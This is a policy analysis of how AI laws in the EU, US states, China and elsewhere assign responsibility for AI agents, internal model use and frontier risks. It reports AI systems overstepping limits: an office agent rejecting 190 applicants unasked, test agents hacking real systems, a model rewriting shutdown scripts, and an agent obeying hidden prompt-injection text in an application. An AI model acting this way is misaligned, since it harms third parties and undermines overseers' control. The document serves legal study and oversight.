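Suppose Employer E's IT department builds a general office agent instead of buying the CV tool. The agent combines Lab A's model, a free open-source framework, a mail and calendar tool from Vendor F, and a web search tool from Vendor G. E's internal guide says the agent is for "email, scheduling and research".

A manager tells an AI agent to clear her inbox by Friday. The inbox contains 200 job applications. Without being asked to assess anyone, the agent reads the CVs, looks up the candidates online, ranks them, books interviews with the top ten and sends rejections to the other 190.

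| Question under the EU AI Act | Likely answer | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the model? | Lab A | Little, since E hasn't changed the model |
| Who provides the system? | Employer E | How much setting-up counts as developing a system |
| What are the framework's authors, F and G? | Suppliers of components | Whether a tool that is itself an agent is a separate system |
| Who deploys the system? | Employer E | Little |
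| Is the system high-risk? | Probably, under the Commission's draft guidelines | Whether a use that nobody requested can be an intended purpose |
| Has anyone changed its purpose? | Probably not | Whether the agent's choice counts as its owner's |

E would become a model provider only by modifying the model itself. The Commission's one-third guideline is based on the computing power used for training, so connecting tools does not count towards the threshold, even if they let the model do much more.

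E is probably the system's provider because the Act's definition of a provider covers a company that builds a system for its own use. If E had bought a finished agent and only connected it to its mail server, the seller would be the provider and E the deployer. Many products fall between these cases. The customer picks the agent's tools from a menu, writes its instructions and names it, and the Act doesn't specify when this amounts to developing a new system. The same problem arises with other AI systems. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), a study of a recruitment tool at a large public organisation, observes that the line between provider and deployer is rarely clear in practice, partly because organisations adapt systems after delivery.

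Vendor F's tool may contain no AI at all. Gardhouse and colleagues consider companies like F the hardest case, because their tools are central to what an agent can do, yet they are neither model providers nor system providers. If the agent is high-risk, E needs a written agreement with F and G, but not with the framework's developers, because their software is free and open-source. If G's search tool is itself an agent that ranks people before it replies, G may be the provider of a separate high-risk system. It is unclear whether a regulator should then assess one system or two.

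E is also the deployer, because it decided to use the agent.

### Whether the purpose has changed

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. E's guide doesn't mention hiring, so on a literal reading the agent isn't high-risk and nobody had to test it for age bias. The Act requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse only for systems that are already high-risk, so the literal reading would also excuse E from considering such misuse.

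Article 25's rule on changes of purpose doesn't obviously help here, because it applies to companies and people, and the agent made the change. By contrast, when HR staff use a chat assistant to rank candidates, a person has chosen that use.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would probably lead to a different result. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant documents. A disclaimer isn't enough if those documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. E excluded no uses and connected the agent to a mailbox that receives job applications, so it would owe the high-risk duties from the day it switched the agent on. This reading protects applicants better, but it could also make many office agents high-risk because their providers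 described them carelessly.

A gap could remain if E had bought the agent from Firm B and Firm B had properly excluded hiring from the agent's intended uses. Firm B would not be the provider of a high-risk system, and E could argue that it wasn't either, because it never asked for any screening. That argument would fail once E discovered the screening and let it continue, because E would then have chosen that use, but 190 people would already have been rejected.

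An agent with a memory can also change gradually. It might learn that the manager tends to interview recent graduates and start ranking them higher. The Act allows a provider to plan for changes in its first assessment, but a shift like this may be neither planned nor recorded. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

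E's transparency duties as a provider already apply. Nannini and colleagues think the duty to disclose the use of AI extends beyond the agent's user to other people the agent affects, such as recipients of its emails.

### What the Commission has said

The European Commission sees no need for a separate category for AI agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, on its AI Act Service Desk, explains that a typical agent contains at least one general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people particularly relevant to agents. It also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it designates the model as having systemic risk. Lab A could therefore face heavier duties partly because its model works well in agents.

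The Commission calls its views "only preliminary". It doesn't explain who the provider is when one company assembles an agent from other companies' parts, or what happens when an agent takes on a high-risk task by itself.

### Laws that start from the decision

Laws that don't depend on an intended purpose are easier to apply to the office agent. Under the GDPR, E is the controller of the applicants' data, and the limits on fully automated decisions apply whether or not anyone planned the rejections. In the UK, the applicants could sue E for discrimination if the ranking put older people at an unjustified disadvantage. From January 2027, E would be a deployer in Colorado because the agent's output decided who got an interview.

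South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's generative AI rules would probably not cover E, because E does not offer the agent to anyone else. China's personal information law would still cover it.

A company is also unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a US court allowed a claim that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another. If that claim succeeds, a vendor like Firm B could be liable alongside the employer.

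### What three papers would change

Nannini and colleagues advise the provider to start by listing everything the agent can do, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it may affect. They also want limits that the model can't override, because the model may ignore an instruction such as "do not delete files", or hostile text in an email may displace that instruction. If an agent only needs to summarise emails, its mail tool should not be able to send them.

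With a read-only mail tool, the office agent could not have sent the 190 rejections. It could still have ranked the applicants and shown the manager the list, so E would also need to stop it from handling job applications or test it for bias. Similarly, Nannini and colleagues suggest that a company selling a general agent platform either block high-risk uses, by contract and by technical means, or build the platform to the strictest standard that its customers' foreseeable uses would require.

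A person may also need to approve irreversible actions, such as sending an email, beforehand. But Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. If the manager had to approve 190 rejections with one click, her approval would shield the IT department from blame more than it would protect the applicants.

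Gardhouse and colleagues focus more on what each company knows. The AI Act assumes that E can manage risks using what its suppliers disclose, but E also needs the technical means to monitor the agent and override it. When several companies' agents interact, no single company has enough information, so they suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body collect it. The AI Office may lack the capacity to do this, since they report that it had 125 staff across six units in late 2025 and struggled to recruit specialists.

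They also compare the AI Act with the frontier laws of California and New York, which make the heaviest duties depend on the developer rather than the system's purpose. This approach avoids the argument over E's inbox but leaves out powerful agents from smaller companies.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* considers whether a regulator could treat an AI agent as an employee, for whose conduct a firm is already responsible. It finds agents less predictable than staff, partly because they may confuse correlation with causation and give reasons unrelated to how they reached a decision. Responsibility for agents and machines also usually depends on what their user could foresee. The paper therefore proposes taking into account each company's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research. A large supplier would benefit from the paper's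 proposal to keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but not from its proposal to extend duties to developers and integrators.

### Guidance in China and Singapore

China has addressed agents directly, but only through policy that creates no binding duties or penalties of its own. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two economic ministries issued Implementation Opinions on agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as implementation guidelines.

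According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Opinions call for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- decisions reserved for the user
- decisions that the agent may take if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may take by itself

Under the Opinions, the user keeps the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it, and the agent must stay within the user's authorisation. These rules address the problem of the office agent more directly than anything in the EU AI Act. The manager authorised the agent to tidy her inbox, and rejecting applicants went well beyond that. But the Opinions don't classify particular decisions or specify whether Lab A, the framework's authors or E should set the boundaries.

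The Opinions also divide agents by sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and may require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. E's agent began as office software, and it is unclear whether screening applicants would move it into the stricter group.

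As part of self-regulation, the Opinions encourage platforms where people build agents, platforms that distribute them, and service providers to adopt fair rules, user agreements and privacy policies that define the rights and responsibilities of suppliers and customers. Much of the division of duties would thus depend on private terms. The Opinions also call for better security in model access, programming interfaces and add-on tools, which could eventually affect companies like F and G. If an agent causes harm in the meantime, the Supreme People's Court's September Opinion tells judges to consider how autonomous the AI was and how far the user could control it.

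Singapore also relies on guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations remain accountable for the agents they use. They should limit an agent's tools and access in advance, require human approval at important points, and divide responsibility among their own managers, technical teams and users. They should also set out their suppliers' responsibilities in contracts. E could follow most of this guidance without first determining whether it is a provider or a deployer.

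### California's case against OpenAI

The first large government lawsuit over runaway agents doesn't depend on AI-specific roles. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco. The defendants are the foundation, its company OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed others.

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, the model library. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to OpenAI, the agents used stolen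 credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

The complaint relies on two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges the company misled the public about its precautions. On this view, the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI, because the wrong was its choice to run them without adequate containment.

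OpenAI has told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while disclosing only 27 cases publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up related profits, and impose $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size the ordered changes would probably matter more than the penalty.

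OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI and four other developers under the Unfair Competition Law a few days earlier. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they list further incidents, such as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

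The case is simpler than the one involving the office agent because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and designed the test environment. A similar claim against Lab A over E's inbox would be harder to make because E chose the tools and the manager gave the instruction. It would also be hard to call one employer's rejections a public nuisance, which requires interference with rights that a community or many people share.

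### Control, a lead party or a contract

One way to divide duties is to ask who controlled each cause of the harm.

| Cause of the 190 rejections | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| The instruction was vague | The manager |
| The agent could send emails | E's IT department, and Vendor F if its tool offers no read-only setting |
| Nobody had to approve the emails | E, and the framework's authors through the default settings |
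| The model went beyond its task | Lab A |

This approach gives each party duties it can carry out, and the method that Brännström and colleagues tested could help to apply it. The method maps every decision in a hiring process, the information behind it and who makes it. But the maps don't allow loops, and an agent often returns to an earlier step to revise its plan. It is also hard to prove afterwards who had control, because an applicant would need the agent's logs to find out whether the instruction, the settings or the model was the main cause of a bad decision.

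Having a lead party makes the applicant's position much simpler. E chose to run the agent and gave it access to the mailbox, so E would be responsible for the result, as it already is under UK equality law. But E can't retrain Lab A's model, so if the model often exceeds its instructions, thousands of employers would each have to guard against the same fault.

Contracts can fit the details of each system, but they work badly for this one. E must accept Lab A's standard terms, and the framework's volunteer authors sign no contract. An agent that finds a new tool while working may have no contract with the tool's supplier. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent to an identified person or company and having software check the agent's contract terms before each action. A term forbidding the agent to reject applicants could have blocked the emails, but somebody at E would have had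 to think of it beforehand. Registration was not needed to identify E, which was already known. It would help more when a harmful agent comes from an unknown source, though the owners of such agents have the least reason to register them.

A combination seems better than any of the three alone. The company that gives an agent its permissions should answer first to the people the agent harms. Model developers and toolmakers should have direct duties for what only they can do, such as testing whether a model exceeds its instructions or offering a read-only setting. Contracts can cover the technical details and cost sharing.

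Even this combination leaves a problem when agents from different companies interact. Suppose an applicant's agent writes the application and adds hidden text telling any AI reader to rank it first, and E's agent obeys. The applicant and E each chose to run one of the agents, but the other 199 applicants would have to show what passed between those agents. They may be unable to do so if neither side kept a full record.

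## Do AI laws cover a developer's internal use of its own models?

Many AI laws apply only once a company sells a model or offers it to the public, so they may not cover models that a developer is still testing internally. For example, OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models in the company's own tests when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California and New York laws cover some internal use. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act does, and the rules in China, South Korea and the UK mostly don't.

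### Testing, research and everyday use

Lab A sells one model, which Firm B's CV tool runs on, and keeps a newer one to itself. Its staff can use the two models in three ways:

- They can test the newer model to decide whether to release it.
- They can use the newer model for research, such as writing code, running experiments or helping to train its successor. Lab A may never release it.
- They can use the released model for Lab A's own business, for instance to write software or shortlist applicants for jobs at Lab A.

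In practice, testing a model overlaps with using it for research. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while still training the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

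Developers also rely heavily on AI in their own work. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. They explain that developers often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. If such a model makes a serious mistake, no customer or journalist would see it, and the mistake could carry over into later models.

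### The incidents in Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside company. Each model had to find hidden information on a fictional target's computer. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal in such tests.

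| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
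| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It was most concerned about Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of that test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

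Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It considers the incidents serious, and more severe than anything it had previously reported, but not a new kind of misbehaviour. It acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of a problem this severe. These are Anthropic's conclusions about its own products, though METR has an agreement to investigate independently, with access to records and staff.

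### California and New York

Lab A's newer model makes the company a frontier developer under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model. Both laws define catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use or deployment", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. Even a stored model that nobody uses can therefore pose a risk that Lab A has to consider, because somebody could steal it.

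If Lab A is a large frontier developer, its published safety framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 also requires the framework to explain how Lab A reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state's law defines "extensively". Lab A could argue that a pilot with 50 engineers is not extensive, and its framework might not require a review until the whole company was using the model.

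Lab A must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's amended Act adds this requirement, which the original lacked. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a developer there must agree any other schedule with the regulator. If internal models are only about two months ahead of public ones, a model could go from its first internal use to its public release between two quarterly summaries. The laws don't specify which changes to a model require an update between summaries.

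The public learns little about internal use from these requirements. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a new model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). The state receives summaries rather than the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way for it to verify those summaries.

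Only large frontier developers must provide the framework and the summaries. A company that uses its best models only internally may never reach the $500 million revenue threshold to count as large, because it earns nothing from selling them.

The other limit is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which every frontier developer must report. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic disclosed its incidents, but it probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of them. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The only remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces New York's definition, which is much the same. If Lab A's newer model broke into a stranger's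 database during a test, Lab A probably wouldn't have to tell either state.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal proposal from September 2025, directs evaluators to look for models that evade human control, but Kwon and Casper find that its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system externally. The later FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use in an emergency.

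### The EU's rules for systems used in-house

The EU AI Act fairly clearly covers in-house systems, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. If Lab A's Dublin office shortlists job applicants with a tool that Lab A has built on its released model, Lab A is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. A coding assistant for the same office is also put into service, but it is not high-risk, so Lab A has few duties for it under the Act's rules on AI systems.

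Article 2 contains two research exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, which covers most of Lab A's testing. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing describes something a provider does deliberately, so an exercise that reached the internet by accident might not count as real-world testing.

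Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It covers research that uses AI, while Article 2(8) covers work on the AI itself. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly because the Act's preamble separately mentions "product-oriented" research. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific partly because of its small scale and purpose. On his reading, training a model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific, while using a model to make the company's chips more efficient would be product-oriented.

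On this reading, Lab A can't rely on Article 2(6) when its newer model helps to build the next product. Pistillo concedes that the line is blurry, since a discovery made for its own sake can end up in a later model. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal for digital public services, also reports requests for the Commission to clarify how the exemptions apply to pre-clinical research and medical products.

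### The dispute over models that are never released

Articles 53 and 55, which set duties for general-purpose models, apply to Lab A's newer model only if Lab A has placed it on the market.

There are three arguments that a developer hasn't placed a general-purpose model on the market under the EU AI Act if only its own staff use it. First, Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that put AI systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The legislature used both terms, so it presumably meant different things by them. Second, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Third, in ordinary language, a model used only by the developer's own staff isn't on any market.

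The case that the Act covers internal use relies mainly on Recital 97 in its preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument for coverage. A model can do little until a developer connects it to other software, so almost any serious internal use would involve a system.

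Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) concludes that the exception doesn't apply to those models.

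The European Commission's later guidelines also list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, alongside programming interfaces and app stores, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission's *General FAQ* specifies that this means internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

Lab A used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the newer model, 20 times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. In the Commission's view, Lab A therefore can't use the exception for internal processes. Lab A might not qualify for the exception anyway if the model writes code for the product that Firm B buys. If engineers in Dublin use the model in this way, the argument that the Act applies seems stronger, and the Commission will enforce the Act as it interprets it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell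 It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

A court could still disagree. A recital helps interpret the articles but can't create a duty that they don't contain. The guidelines aren't binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Pistillo himself doubts the broadest argument, that giving staff a model for business use already counts as "placing on the market", because this would leave hardly any difference between that term and "putting into service".

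Lab A may also be able to avoid the question by keeping the newer model away from its Dublin office, because the definitions refer to use in the Union or on the Union market. The Act does cover some systems abroad if their output is used in the Union. Pistillo thinks this could include research results that a lab sends to its European staff, but the rule refers to systems and doesn't mention models.

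### What the EU requires before release

Developers can show they comply with the model duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

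When a signatory releases a model, it must give the AI Office a report on how it has used the model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office would therefore learn about Lab A's internal use of its newer model, but perhaps only after months of use. If Lab A never released the model, Kwon and Casper expect the main document to be the company's general safety framework, which contains much less detail about any one model.

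The Act itself requires earlier notice. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has also been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them since August 2026. These powers are useful for a model that Lab A intends to sell. But Pistillo cautions that pre-release duties apply only to models that the Act covers, so they don't resolve the dispute over whether it covers a model that Lab A never intends to sell.

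### China, Colorado, South Korea and the UK

The exemption in Article 2 of China's Interim Measures covers Lab A's research with the newer model and its internal use of the released one, since neither is a service to the public. Testing is relevant only because a company must submit a safety assessment before it launches a public service. The ethics review measures apply to research, but using a model to write code for its successor doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of project that need expert review.

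Colorado's 2024 Act exempted research, testing and development before a system went on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer that used its own high-risk system didn't have to produce the documentation required of developers unless it supplied the system to an unaffiliated company. Lab A's research use is outside the 2026 Act because writing code doesn't decide whether anyone gets a job or loan. If Lab A uses its released model to shortlist its own job applicants, it is a deployer, like Employer E.

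South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to a developer only if it also provides its AI to others, so Lab A would have no duties for its newer model while it used that model only internally. Lab A is an operator for the model it sells in South Korea, but that status probably doesn't extend to its own staff's use of the model.

The UK has no AI-specific law on any of the three situations, though equality law would apply to Lab A's own shortlisting. Hacking is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but a person commits the basic offence only if they know the access is unauthorised. That knowledge would be hard to prove against a developer that believed its test was sealed off from the internet.

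### The case for covering internal use

Release is a poor starting point for duties about a model's dangerous abilities, because the model has them before anyone outside the company can use it. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could act outside its instructions, as Anthropic's models did. The companies those models broke into had no contract with Anthropic and had not agreed to take part in a test. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, whose makers must submit trial plans before testing them on people.

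Developers have a fair concern that a detailed risk assessment could reveal trade secrets about what an unreleased model can do and how the company built it. SB 53 addresses much of this concern. Developers submit their internal-use summaries confidentially, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers can also redact trade secrets from their published frameworks. The drawback is that outside researchers can't check whether the state has missed something.

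The burden on research is a better reason for caution. A lab may train many experimental versions of a model, and fully assessing each one would slow its work, including its safety work. Researchers sometimes build a badly behaved model on purpose to learn how to detect or correct it. A duty to report every failure in a test might also lead companies to test less. These are reasons to apply duties only when a model shows a large increase in ability or is widely used inside the company. They don't excuse a company from reporting a test that damages somebody else's computers.

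Inspection is the hardest problem because a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circle in which regulators need information to oversee developers but can compel its disclosure only through oversight. Even the developer may not know what its models have done. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and missed the fourth incident. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found the missing records and identified the incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, 9.2 million of which needed a second review by Claude, and found no other cases as severe.

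An inspector who received a short summary every three months would have been unlikely to find that incident. The request from an outside investigator helped uncover it, which suggests that the law should give someone similar access. METR's agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Anthropic entered into that agreement voluntarily, but a law could require large developers to keep records of internal use, tell the regulator about each model above a set level of ability, and open those records to an independent investigator after a serious incident. Protecting employees who report dangers, as California does for safety staff, would also help, since they may be the only people who see what an internal model does.

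### The three situations by jurisdiction

| | Testing before release | Research with an unreleased model | Internal use of a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Large frontier developers: framework. All frontier developers: reports of critical safety incidents | The same, plus regular summaries from large developers | The same as for research, if training took more than 10^26 operations |
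| EU, model duties | Development work is exempt, but providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and assess risks before release | Disputed; the Commission's view covers models with systemic risk | Apply, because the model is already on the market |
| EU, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Exempt, except for real-world tests | Only for a listed use, such as hiring | Only for a listed use |
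| China | Safety assessment before a public launch | Outside the generative AI rules; ethics review may apply | Outside the generative AI rules |
| Colorado, 2026 Act | None, unless the test affects a real consequential decision | None, unless the model influences a consequential decision | Deployer's duties for consequential decisions |
| South Korea | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none for the internal use itself |
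| UK | None specific to AI; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | None specific to AI | None specific to AI; equality and data protection law apply |

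## What does each allocation mean for the risks of frontier models?

Frontier risk is the danger that a highly capable model's abilities will contribute to large-scale harm, for example if the model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack, or acts outside its developer's control. The developer decides how to train and test such a model and whether to release it. Employer E has no influence over whether the model behind its CV tool can explain how to grow a pathogen, even if it follows every instruction for the tool.

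### Four cases in six jurisdictions

Suppose Lab A has revenue above $500 million a year and now releases its newer model, which it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

1. Lab A runs a public chatbot on the model, and the chatbot gives a user detailed help with a biological weapon.
2. Lab A publishes the weights for anyone to download and offers no service.
3. Firm B downloads those weights, uses about 10^21 operations to train away the model's refusals, and opens a public chatbot on the result.
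4. Lab A is a foreign company, and Reseller D sells local businesses access to the model under Lab A's name.

The table shows who has duties under AI and online safety laws that bear on this kind of risk, before and after any harm.

| | 1. Public chatbot | 2. Open weights | 3. Weakened safeguards | 4. Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Lab A. Before: notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. After: report serious incidents | Lab A, with the same duties | Unclear whether Lab A or Firm B | Lab A, through a representative in the EU. Nothing for D |
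| China | Lab A. Before: safety assessment and filing. After: stop the output, correct the model and report | Probably nobody | Firm B, with Lab A's duties from case 1 | Probably nobody, unless a customer offers the model to the public |
| California | Lab A. Before: publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a transparency report. After: report critical safety incidents | Lab A, with the same duties | Lab A for the original release. Nothing for B | Lab A on paper. Nothing for D |
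| Colorado | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| UK | Lab A, if the Online Safety Act covers the chatbot. Before: assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. After: remove it | Nobody | Firm B, on the same condition | Nobody |
| South Korea | Lab A, if the system meets the decree's other conditions. Before: assess and reduce risks. After: respond to accidents | Probably Lab A, with the same duties | Unclear | Lab A, on the same conditions. D only gives notices and labels |

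General law also applies, mostly after the harm has occurred. Whoever makes the weapon commits a crime, and victims may be able to sue a careless company, though in China they would have to prove fault. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, according to the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's Opinion, developers and providers are expected to take more care, relative to users, as AI becomes more autonomous. As Shavell's argument implies, the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

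### Open weights

In the EU and California, Lab A's duties begin no later than release, whether it offers the model as a chatbot or releases the weights. The EU's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk. China's generative AI rules begin with a service to the public, which Lab A doesn't offer if it only releases the weights. A company that runs the weights as a public chatbot has to file. The rules don't cover a person who runs the weights at home, because no one is providing a service to the public.

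The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, measured how much a model's risks can depend on the way it is released. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models' weights, commissioned the tests but had no say over the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails, the extra protections a provider adds when it runs a model on its own servers. The model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Guardrails also raised its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the risk, with the largest gain in biology.

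Anyone who downloads the model gets it without those guardrails. The 40% figure warrants some caution because the model often identified this kind of test as a test. Concordia AI also found that the model's raw abilities were less dangerous than those of the best closed and open models, so the result raises more concern about the next few models than about this one.

Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the nonprofit SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the dangerous tasks it received. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

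Nobody can recall published weights, so duties that apply after release do much less to reduce the risks of an open model. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its developer can mitigate the risks. Neither the EU nor California has made this a clear legal test for publishing weights, though the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks comes closer.

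Holding weights back has a real drawback. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, after more restricted American models proved less useful.

### Weakened safeguards and foreign developers

Firm B's fine-tuning falls far below the EU's one-third guideline, so it probably doesn't make Firm B a model provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is then responsible for the modified model. Orrick interprets this to mean that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. On that reading, Lab A would be responsible for safeguards that Firm B removed. But the Act doesn't require Firm B to tell Lab A about the change, and with open weights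 Lab A may never learn that Firm B exists.

Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to require reports of modifications, give themselves audit rights and restrict some changes. That could work if Lab A sells access to ten large customers. Lab A could also forbid the removal of safeguards in the licence for a public download, but it would have to find the people who ignore the licence. Unless the Commission treats removing the refusals as a significant change, Firm B can fairly argue that its only obligation is to tell users that they are talking to AI.

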